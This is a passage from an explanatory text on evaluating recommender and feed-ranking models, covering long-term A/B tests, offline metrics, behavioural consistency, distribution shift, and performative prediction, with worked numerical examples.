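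An A/B test produces new labels, but they may be the same kind as the old ones. If success is measured by session length, for example, posts that keep people scrolling after they have had enough would do well. A test that randomises viewers also can't show how the people who supply the posts or advertisements will respond.

### When the early result points the wrong way

To see later effects, a company can keep a holdout group of users who get none of its new features. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes Facebook's as a way to measure what many changes add up to over a longer period. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected two long comparisons in which the first weeks were misleading, and Sigerson and colleagues add a third:

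| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures, such as a penalty for clickbait, from one group's ranking | Posts shown up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |

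In each case, a team that based its decision on the early figures would have kept the clickbait, the tabloid videos or the extra notifications. But the evidence for the later results is thin. Cunningham and colleagues took the first two from books, and none of the three comes with a figure for its size.

Reversals like these seem to be uncommon. The workshop experts largely agreed that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right, and that the published literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. But they named changes to content quality and relevance as one of the main exceptions, and feed ranking involves such changes. They also conceded that systematic evidence is scarce, since companies run few long tests and tend to stop the ones that are going badly.

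The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared the conclusions analysts would draw from 14 days of data with those they would draw from 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but for changes that deserved a launch on the 63-day results, recall was only 79% and 65%. Agreement can be high while recall is modest, for the same reason that a model can be 94% accurate without predicting a single reply. If 10 of 100 changes deserve a launch and the short test finds 7 of them and makes no other mistakes, it agrees with the long test 97% of the time but misses 3 of the 10 changes worth launching.

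Long tests have also supported ranking by engagement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Several platforms told them that users with such feeds were also less likely to keep coming back, an effect that lasted for months or years. Predicted engagement is evidently a good guide to whether people return, at least compared with chronological order.

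### How Google measured the habit of ignoring ads

To measure a slow effect, engineers have to separate it from the immediate one. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, faced this problem at Google when they studied "ads blindness", the tendency of people to stop clicking on search ads after seeing too many poor ones. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, its clicks will differ because there are more ads on the page, and perhaps also because people have learned to ignore them. The immediate effect is usually much larger and shifts with the season and with every other update, which makes the slow one hard to detect.

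Their first solution was to show both groups the same ads after the test ended. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people learned during the test. This worked, but the engineers had to wait months for a result.

Their second solution gave daily results. The long-term group saw the extra ads every day. Each day the engineers also drew a new random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the usual number, and showed them the extra ads for that day only. The two groups then saw the same thing on the same day and differed only in their history. (Google identified people by cookies, small files stored in a browser, so "people" here really means browsers.)

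Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra ads bring 8% more clicks from the newly drawn group, and that the long-term group clicks 10% less than the newly drawn group. In the long run, clicks are 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972 times what they would be without the extra ads, a loss of nearly 3%, although a one-week test would have shown a gain.

The engineers followed ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them. In each, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off, and it could rise or fall. The underlying conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, including the quality of the pages they led to, drove these shifts.

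In 2011, these results led Google to change the formula that ranks ads in its auctions to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. They later led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures, so outsiders can't check the claim about the business. They answer the concern that browsers which keep their cookies for months may be unusual by pointing out that this would not explain why ad quality predicts the size of the effect.

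### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

Three months may still be too short. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes a test on the music service Pandora that ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered almost 35 million listeners. Each of nine groups got a different combination of three, four or six interruptions an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per interruption. Because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser, the groups actually got between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

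By the last month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect grew for a year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. Analysts who stopped after a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. They would have got the direction right, which fits the experts' view that reversals are rare, but a company weighing lost listeners against advertising revenue also needs to know the size of the effect.

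Only about 18% of the decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service. The rest came from people who listened on fewer days or had stopped altogether. Session length, which is the easiest to measure in a short test, was therefore the least affected.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora test that changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. As in the earlier test, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, but the effect on decisions to subscribe settled in less than six months. Even within one company, the right length for a test depends on the outcome being measured.

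Engineers also have to decide whom to count at the end. Suppose 1,000 people each listen for ten hours a month, and after a change 50 of them leave while the rest listen as before. The average per active listener is still ten hours, but total listening has fallen by 5%. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term but still lose value because people leave. Their method, developed at Huawei, uses a single short test to estimate both the lasting effect and the loss from departures.

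### Why builders still need offline scores

Despite these problems, offline scores are useful for screening models before live testing. A team with 200 versions of a model can score them all on yesterday's log and discard the ones that predict badly, without showing anybody a bad feed. Testing every version live would be expensive and would take weeks and a share of the traffic. The differences between good versions are also often so small that only a very large company could detect them in a live test.

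Offline scores can also track live results well when a team knows its own system. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) comes from a delivery service where offline gains had consistently carried over to live use, and they did so again with the first version of its new ranker. In a two-week test, orders from shops that were new to the customer rose by 5.5%, and the share of visits that ended in an order rose by 0.16%. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) compared eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Offline and online results were correlated, but further offline gains brought smaller and smaller online gains. That would explain why a score can help a team reject poor models but be little help in choosing between two strong ones.

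A company can test which offline measures track online results. Wilm and Normann (2025) describe such a test at the German retailer OTTO in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*. They used a single model to serve several groups of customers at once, with a different balance of offline scores for each group, and observed which scores rose and fell with clicks, purchases and units sold.

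Scores also make comparisons fair, since everyone who predicts the same labels on the same held-out data faces the same task. The Netflix Prize depended on this, and its contestants improved on the company's system by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months.

### Questions to ask of a reported score

Suppose a company announces that its new model predicts replies with an AUC of 0.90. Four questions would help a reader evaluate this score.

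The score is based on replies that arrived before some deadline. If the company wants to know what interests people, it should also report a score against the answers viewers give when asked, even if it has these for only a few hundred showings.

The old system chose which posts people saw, and heavy users supply most of the records. Someone who opens the app twenty times a day counts twenty times as much toward the score as someone who opens it once, unless the company averages within each person first. The model may work much less well for occasional users, and short live tests also tend to miss them.

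If the company split the rows into training and test sets at random rather than by date, the 0.90 may partly reflect knowledge of the future. The company should be able to give the date that separates its training data from its test data.

**Compared with what simple rule?** Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, show why this matters. Their rule takes the last one or two products a person reviewed, looks up which products other people went on to next, and ranks those by how similar their descriptions are. It involves no training. On Amazon's sports products it reached an NDCG@10 of 0.029, compared with 0.021 for the best of seven trained models, and on CDs it reached 0.043, compared with 0.030. Of 94 recent papers on a newer type of recommender, 86.6% had used Amazon's review data. The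 rule was competitive on 10 of 14 datasets, so more elaborate models do earn their cost on some tasks. (The tests apparently had no common cut-off date, so leakage may have helped the rule, but its rivals had the same advantage.)

For replies, a suitable rule would rank posts by how often the viewer has replied to their authors before. If that rule alone gives an AUC of 0.88, a new model with an AUC of 0.90 has added 0.02.

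## Testing whether behaviour repeats in another setting

A rule that ranks posts by how often a viewer has replied to their authors can do well because people repeat themselves. But a company tests such a rule, and any model compared with it, on its own log. A good score therefore shows that people repeat themselves in the settings the log covers, but not what they will do at another hour, in another country or when they are in less of a hurry. Since the 1920s, psychologists have measured how far behaviour carries over from one situation to another, and they have found that this depends heavily on how similar the situations are.

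### How consistent people are

In 1929, Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. To find out whether some boys were generally outgoing, he collected daily records of their behaviour, including how much each boy talked at the table and how much of the time he played alone. The average correlation between situations was only about 0.14. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) reports that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to switch to social psychology.

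Walter Mischel reviewed decades of such research in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He found that people's rank on almost any trait varied considerably from one kind of situation to another, and he concluded that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Critics of personality traits later argued that correlations between behaviour in different situations seldom exceed 0.30 or 0.40.

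A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, argues that a correlation of 0.40 is not small. If half of a group will do something and a psychologist predicts which half, the share of correct predictions is 0.5 + r/2, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.40 therefore gives 70% correct predictions, compared with 50% by chance. Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 would give 57%.

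Seymour Epstein made a different reply in 1979. He argued that single acts are hard to predict because each depends partly on the occasion, but that these influences tend to cancel out in an average over many occasions. Suppose any two situations correlate at r. If we average a person's behaviour over k situations, and again over k others, the correlation between the two averages is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

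The person's steady tendency is in every situation, so averaging preserves it, while the variation peculiar to each situation shrinks. The correlation between an average over k situations and one new act rises much more slowly:

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With Newcomb's 0.14, the formulas give these results:

| Situations averaged | Correlation with another average | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
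| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

The average's correlation with one new act can't exceed √0.14, or about 0.37, no matter how many situations go into it. A long log may therefore be a good guide to how many replies someone will write next month but a poor guide to whether she will reply to the next post. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found a similar contrast in reports that 42 people gave on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent across situations, but people's average levels tended to be stable and consistent.

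Averaging a person's behaviour also discards information about how it varies between situations. Mischel imagines two people who are equally aggressive overall. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to people who have power over him, and the other is the reverse. In a study at an American college, Mischel and a colleague observed how conscientious students were in classrooms, dormitories and the library. A student could be above average in one kind of situation and below average in another, but behaviour within very similar situations was stable over time. A model can use this pattern only if its data include the situation a person is in, and not just her average.

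Correlations also leave out changes that affect everyone. As W. W. Norton points out, almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, yet the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue. Similarly, a model in a new setting may rank people as well as before, and so keep its AUC, even when its probabilities are far too high.

### Where past behaviour is a good guide

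A log of past behaviour is most useful for predicting habits. *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) combines 64 studies of how well past behaviour predicts people's intentions or later behaviour. It separates acts people can do daily or weekly in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt or going to church, from acts that come up once or twice a year in changing settings, such as giving blood or getting a flu shot. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for correct predictions to the paper's correlations.

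| Behaviour | Correlation of past with future | Correct predictions, if half do it |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviours | 0.39 | 70% |
| Frequent, in a stable setting | 0.59 | 80% |
| Rare, in a changing setting | 0.27 | 64% |

One explanation is that repetition ties an act to the place, time and people around it, so that people repeat it in those surroundings with little thought. When the surroundings change, or the act is rare, people have to decide what to do, and their intentions matter more. In a model that included both predictors, past behaviour had a weight of 0.45 and intention 0.27 for frequent acts, compared with 0.12 and 0.62 for rare ones. A company trying to predict a rare act may therefore learn more from asking people about their plans than from records of what they have done.

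The study can't show how much of this difference comes from stability alone, because frequent acts usually happened in stable settings and Ouellette and Wood combined the two properties. Each of the last two correlations in the table also rests on just five studies. *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), a later review of 267 studies, also found that habit predicted behaviour better when people could repeat an act often in a stable setting. Intention predicted behaviour about equally well whether or not they could. Habit, intention and past behaviour together explained only about 24% of the variation in what people did. Most of the studies in the review relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, which may contain errors that a log would not.

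In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) followed 115 students who were transferring to a new university. The students reported on their exercise, newspaper reading and television watching a month before and a month after the move. Habits survived only where relevant parts of the setting stayed the same, for example where someone who had read the paper with other people still did so. In some cases, students whose setting had changed began to act on their current intentions rather than out of habit. The students weren't randomly assigned to keep or lose their old surroundings, so other differences between them may have contributed to the results.

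This suggests that if someone opens a feed app at breakfast every day, a log of her behaviour should predict well whether she will open it at breakfast again. The log should predict less well after she changes jobs, moves abroad or gets a new phone with the app on a different screen. Her old records are still accurate, but the cues that prompted the behaviour may be gone.

### Two ways the data can shift

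Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The distribution D, which the formula for a model's expected loss treats as fixed, has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each situation x occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each action y is in that situation. In a covariate shift, the mix of situations changes but people behave as before in each one. In a concept shift, people behave differently in the same situation. (A model can cause either shift itself, by changing what people see.)

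Suppose a viewer clicks on 30% of the gossip posts she sees at night and 5% of those she sees by day, and 80% of the gossip posts in her log come from the night. A model that doesn't know the hour learns the average:

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

The model predicts a 25% chance that she will click on a gossip post at any hour, which is slightly too low at night and five times too high by day. If she clicks on 10% of news posts whatever the hour, the model will rank gossip above news at lunchtime, when news should come first. An ordinary held-out score won't reveal this error. If the engineers choose the held-out rows at random, about 80% of the gossip posts in them will also come from the night, and she will have clicked on about 25% of the held-out gossip posts overall, as the model predicted.

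Now suppose she starts using the app equally by day and by night. Her overall click rate falls to 17.5%, although her behaviour at each hour is unchanged. Engineers can correct the average by weighting each old row by its new share divided by its old share, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for night rows and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for day rows. But a model that always predicts 17.5% is still wrong both at night and by day. A model that includes the hour as a feature can learn the separate rates, 30% at night and 5% by day, which remain correct however she divides her use.

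If a scandal ends and her night-time rate falls from 30% to 15%, neither remedy works, and the engineers need new labels. Reweighting the old rows doesn't help because they contain no information about the new rate, and using the hour doesn't help because it is the same as before.

Whether a shift counts as a change of taste or a change of situation depends partly on what the log records. If a model leaves out the hour, a user's move towards daytime use looks like a change of taste, because the same post now draws fewer clicks from her. Many apparent changes in behaviour may be unrecorded changes in situation.

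### Hurried choices on Facebook

Logs rarely record whether someone acted in haste. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether haste matters by auditing two of Facebook's ranking systems. News Feed ranks posts, including those by a user's friends, and "People You May Know" ranks people the user might add as friends. Scrolling through posts usually takes less thought than deciding whom to befriend. In a survey, 300 users described their friend choices as more deliberate on all nine measures.

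In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens with an interviewer, who recorded the first 60 posts in each user's feed. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. The interviewers also noted the apparent race of the people who posted, without telling the users that the study concerned race. 436 of the users also went through their first 60 friend suggestions.

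At the same level of stated interest, News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher than posts by other friends. The friend-suggestion system showed no detectable difference, and the data ruled out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.19 positions. The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed again favoured the user's own group, by 1.11 positions. The friend suggestions again showed no clear difference, but because the sample was smaller, a difference of up to 0.84 positions could not be ruled out.

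Agan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the setting in which people made the recorded choices. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group more when they act quickly. If users like their own group's posts slightly more often while scrolling, a model that learns from those likes will predict the same preference and rank posts accordingly. Even if the model predicts hurried likes correctly, it would be wrong about what the same users would choose with time to think, which makes this a case of the inversion problem.

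Ranking can also turn a small difference in behaviour into a large difference in the order of posts. Suppose people click on 18% of posts by their own group and 17% of otherwise identical posts by others. A model that learns these rates will put every post by the user's own group above every similar post by someone else.

To test the effect of haste directly, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation came from a stranger with a randomly assigned name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a message saying this was plenty. Others had five minutes, a message saying this was not much, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. A second experiment had 753 white men as participants. The researchers trained one model on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the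 same held-out people.

| Advantage of the participant's own group | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: chance of choosing the film | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Experiment 1: model's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2: chance of choosing the film | +0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| Experiment 2: model's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory, although a clear effect among hurried people and a weaker one among unhurried people doesn't by itself show that the two effects differ. The second fits less well, because neither effect on people's choices was distinguishable from zero, and the effect was smaller among hurried people. Even so, rankings from the model trained on hurried choices were more biased towards the participant's own group than those from the model trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues attribute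 this to averaging, which removes much of the noise in individual choices and so makes a small bias easier to detect. But a model can also learn a difference that arose by chance among the people it was trained on, so the rankings are weaker evidence than a difference in the choices themselves.

The inference from the laboratory to Facebook is even weaker. News Feed and the friend-suggestion system differ in much more than how hastily people use them, and outsiders don't know what data either system learns from. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend, so the two comparisons don't control for the same thing. News Feed might also favour closer friends, who might more often belong to the user's own group. The pattern remained for posts by people outside the family, which partly answers this objection. The researchers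 describe the Facebook results as suggestive of the theory's practical importance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, whose article shares two authors with the audit, present haste more confidently as a cause. The audit is good evidence that News Feed favoured users' own groups, but not that haste was the reason.

### Flu searches and family surveys

Google Flu Trends is the standard example of a behavioural signal that stopped working. From 2008, Google used searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, a figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published with a delay. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks from August 2011, and reached more than double the official figure during the 2012–13 season.

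Google had tested 50 million search terms to find those that best fitted 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms, such as those about high school basketball, will fit because they are popular in winter rather than because people have flu. Such terms work as long as flu occurs in its usual season. The first version of the system missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, which began in the spring.

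Google also changed its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have produced more flu searches from the same amount of flu, which would be a concept shift. Lazer and his co-authors thought such changes were a likely cause of the later errors, but they could not test this without Google's data.

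A much simpler forecast, based on CDC figures from two weeks earlier, had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google's search-based flu estimates. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. The searches still contained useful information, but Google needed to keep checking them against newer official figures.

Prediction can also fail without any shift between the training and test data. Matthew Salganik, who had run the Music Lab experiment, organised the Fragile Families Challenge with Ian Lundberg and others. They gave researchers data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth, with 12,942 variables per family up to the time the child was nine. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a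 Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) reports the results from 160 teams.

Predictions were scored with R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries.

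The test families came from the same study as the training families, so a different population can't explain the low scores. Six years passed between the last recorded data and the outcomes, and much can happen to a family in that time that earlier surveys couldn't record. Most of the outcomes also depend on other people, such as landlords, teachers and employers. The result therefore applies more to long forecasts of people's lives than to predictions of next week's clicks, which cover a short period and often concern habitual acts.

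### Centaur and other settings

A newer approach is to train one model on behaviour from enough settings that it can predict behaviour in a new one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in nearly all the experiments they compared.

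The researchers also tested Centaur on three changed tasks. In the first, a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships. The second gave people three options where the training data had only two. The third used logical reasoning, a domain missing from the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices well in all three, which is better evidence of transfer than a score on randomly held-out data.

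Critics questioned what these tests establish. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur's behaviour diverged systematically from people's when it had to generate a whole series of choices itself. Centaur saw each person's earlier choices in the original tests before it predicted the next one, so some of its accuracy could come from people repeating themselves within a session. A company simulating users in a setting with no log would have no earlier choices to supply.

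### Splitting the log by setting

Engineers can test for these problems by holding out a whole setting instead of random rows. To test for change over time, they can train on earlier months and test on several later ones, since a single month may be unusual. To test transfer between places, they can train on every country but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each country. They can do the same with situations, such as day and night, phone and computer, or the start and end of a session.

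They should not simply compare the errors in different settings, because behaviour in one setting may be harder to predict than in another. In the gossip example, the model that predicts 25% has a lower log loss by day than at night, even though its daytime predictions are much worse. A fair comparison is with a model trained on data from the setting itself:

| Setting | Real click rate | Loss when predicting 25% | Loss when predicting the real rate | Difference |
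|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 30% | 0.617 | 0.611 | 0.006 |
| Day | 5% | 0.343 | 0.199 | 0.144 |

The difference is over twenty times as large during the day. Checking calibration for daytime showings alone would also reveal the fault, since the model predicts 25 clicks per hundred showings and only five occur. The engineers should train both models on the same number of rows, because otherwise the difference may only reflect that one had more data.

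If adding the hour as a feature nearly eliminates the difference, the hour was the missing information. If the difference remains, the engineers can try other features of the situation. If none of them helps, and a model trained on recent labels from the same setting does much better, people's behaviour has probably changed and the old labels are out of date.

These tests are possible only if the log includes the setting. Each label should therefore include the local time, country, device and app version, as well as how long the session had lasted and how quickly the person acted. Engineers can't reliably reconstruct most of these details later. The app version matters because of cases like Google's, where a change to the product may alter what people do. Some of this information is sensitive, so a company may store broad categories, such as "evening" or "hurried", instead of exact times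 and speeds.

The number of settings also limits what the tests can show. Even with a million rows from one election campaign, a random split can't show how people will behave during the next. If the company plans to launch in a country where it has no users, it can use the errors from other countries to estimate how large the drop in accuracy might be, but it will need labels from the new country to measure it.

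## Working out what happens when a prediction changes its outcome

Labels from a new country also depend on the model used there, because people can respond only to what it shows them. If a higher predicted click rate moves a post up the page, the prediction may itself lead to more clicks. So the last of the four assumptions behind recorded labels, that predictions don't change behaviour, can fail even when nothing else about the setting differs.

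Economists had recognised this problem by 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought that any authoritative, widely published forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. If farmers read that wheat will be expensive next year, many will plant wheat, and the price may fall.

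Researchers use the word "performativity" for the causal effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an act instead of describing one, as when someone apologises by saying "I apologise".

### The theorem of 1954

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern in 1954. Simon considered both voters who switch to the candidate ahead in a forecast and voters who switch to the one behind. All three argued that a forecaster can, in principle, still publish a number that comes true, even if people react to it.

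Let p be the share of the vote that a forecaster publishes for a candidate, and g(p) the share she then receives. For example, a forecast of 0.55 might lead to a result of 0.58. A forecast comes true if g(p) = p. Such a forecast exists if g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

The proof uses the difference g(p) − p. Because a vote share must lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at least zero at p = 0, where it equals g(0), and at most zero at p = 1, where it equals g(1) − 1. The difference is continuous, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point g(p) = p. For many outcomes at once, the proof requires a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

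This is only a partial answer to Morgenstern. The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right number when nobody knows g, and there may be several right numbers. If voters like to back a winner, forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% might each come true once published, and the forecaster would in effect choose the result by picking which one to publish.

### A post that earns clicks from its own prediction

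Suppose the share of viewers who click on a post is

click rate = 0.2 + 0.6 × predicted click rate

The 0.2 is the click rate the post would get without promotion. The rest comes from its position, which improves as the prediction rises. The company's first model predicts 0.1, so the post gets a rate of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The company retrains on those clicks and predicts 0.26, which moves the post up and raises its rate to 0.356. Further rounds give 0.414, 0.448 and 0.469. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, where the predictions settle because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

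The model now predicts that half of the viewers will click, and half do. Only a fifth would have clicked without promotion, but neither a held-out score nor a calibration check would reveal the problem.

A company can't learn it from the settled log either, because a post that half of all viewers would click on in any position produces the same records. In the earlier rounds, however, when the prediction rose by 0.16, from 0.1 to 0.26, the click rate rose by 0.096, from 0.26 to 0.356, and 0.096/0.16 = 0.6. A company that kept its old predictions could work out both numbers in the formula, provided nothing else had changed between rounds.

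Performativity overlaps with position bias here. Propensity weights can remove the effect of a better position if it only helps people notice the post, but not if it makes people want the post more, as the download counts in Music Lab did for songs.

The feedback can also reverse the order of two posts. A second post whose click rate is 0.15 + 0.75 times the prediction settles at 0.6. It ranks above the first because a good position raises its click rate more, though fewer people would click on it without promotion.

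### Predictions that defeat themselves

Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd driving home from a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. A navigation app predicts that a country road will be faster. Many drivers take that road because of the prediction, and it jams.

In this numerical example, the app predicts the share of drivers who will take the country road. The higher the predicted share, the more drivers avoid it. The table compares the post with two such roads, with retraining after every round.

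| Round | Post: 0.2 + 0.6p | Road: 0.8 − 0.6p | Road with warier drivers: 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| After 1 round | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.9 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.1 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.9 |
| After 4 rounds | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.1 |
| Eventually | 0.5 | 0.5 | never settles |

With the warier drivers, a prediction of 0.5 would come true, as the 1954 theorem guarantees, but retraining never reaches it. The predictions swing between 0.1 and 0.9 for as long as the company keeps retraining.

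Medical predictions can bring about the outcomes they predict or prevent them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction is recorded as correct. The paper contrasts these with models that estimate the risk of readmission to hospital. A high estimate there prompts follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays well and the prediction is recorded as an error. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore favour the first, even though its prediction may have led to a death and the second model's prediction helped the patient.

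### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this feedback into the mathematics of machine learning. It replaces the fixed distribution D in the formula for a model's expected loss with D(θ), the distribution of features and labels that results from using the model. Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map is the rule that gives the resulting distribution for every possible model.

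The map covers changes in both features and labels. A bank that charges risky applicants more interest makes them more likely to default, which changes the labels. Applicants who know about the model may alter their payment patterns to look safer, which changes the features. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could account for the effect of interest rates by predicting default separately for each rate it might charge. They consider applicants who adapt to the model harder to handle, because this behaviour breaks the patterns the model learned from old records.

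A performatively stable model is one that looks optimal on the data its own use produces. If the company retrains on those data, it gets the same model back. In the click example, the stable model predicts 0.5.

Whether retraining leads to a stable model depends on how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

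The right-hand side contains the distance between the two models' numbers. W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If predictions of 0.4 and 0.5 produce click rates of 0.44 and 0.50, 6% of the labels must change from 0 to 1 to turn the first set into the second, so W is 0.06, or 0.6 times the difference between the predictions.

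The retraining theorem needs two more quantities, which describe the loss. The last column gives their values for squared error, (label − prediction)².

| Symbol | Meaning | Click example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | The most the data can shift per unit of change in the model | 0.6 |
| β | The most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the model | 2 |
| γ | The least curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises away from its minimum | 2 |

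If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it. After k rounds,

distance from the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × distance at the start

The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd. The slopes of the average loss on those data then differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two new minima lie at most βεd/γ apart. If βε/γ is below 1, every round brings the models closer together, and repeated rounds bring them to the same point.

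For clicks and squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition requires that a prediction move the outcome by less than the prediction's own size. The post meets this condition with a sensitivity of 0.6, and its prediction comes within 0.01 of the stable one after eight rounds. The road with warier drivers doesn't meet it, because its sensitivity is 1. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is missing.

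### Learning and steering

A stable model need not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. A company can check whether its model is stable with the data it has, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would have to know how people would respond to every model it has not launched.

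Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this difference to separate two ways of getting a low error. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of a new model θ on the data produced by the current model φ. The loss after launching θ is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they behave now. The difference in brackets measures steering, or how much the error changes because the new model changes what people do. Suppose the feed currently predicts 0.5 for the post and half of the viewers click:

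| New prediction | Error on current data | Change from steering | Error after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.340 | −0.108 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.300 | 0.200 |

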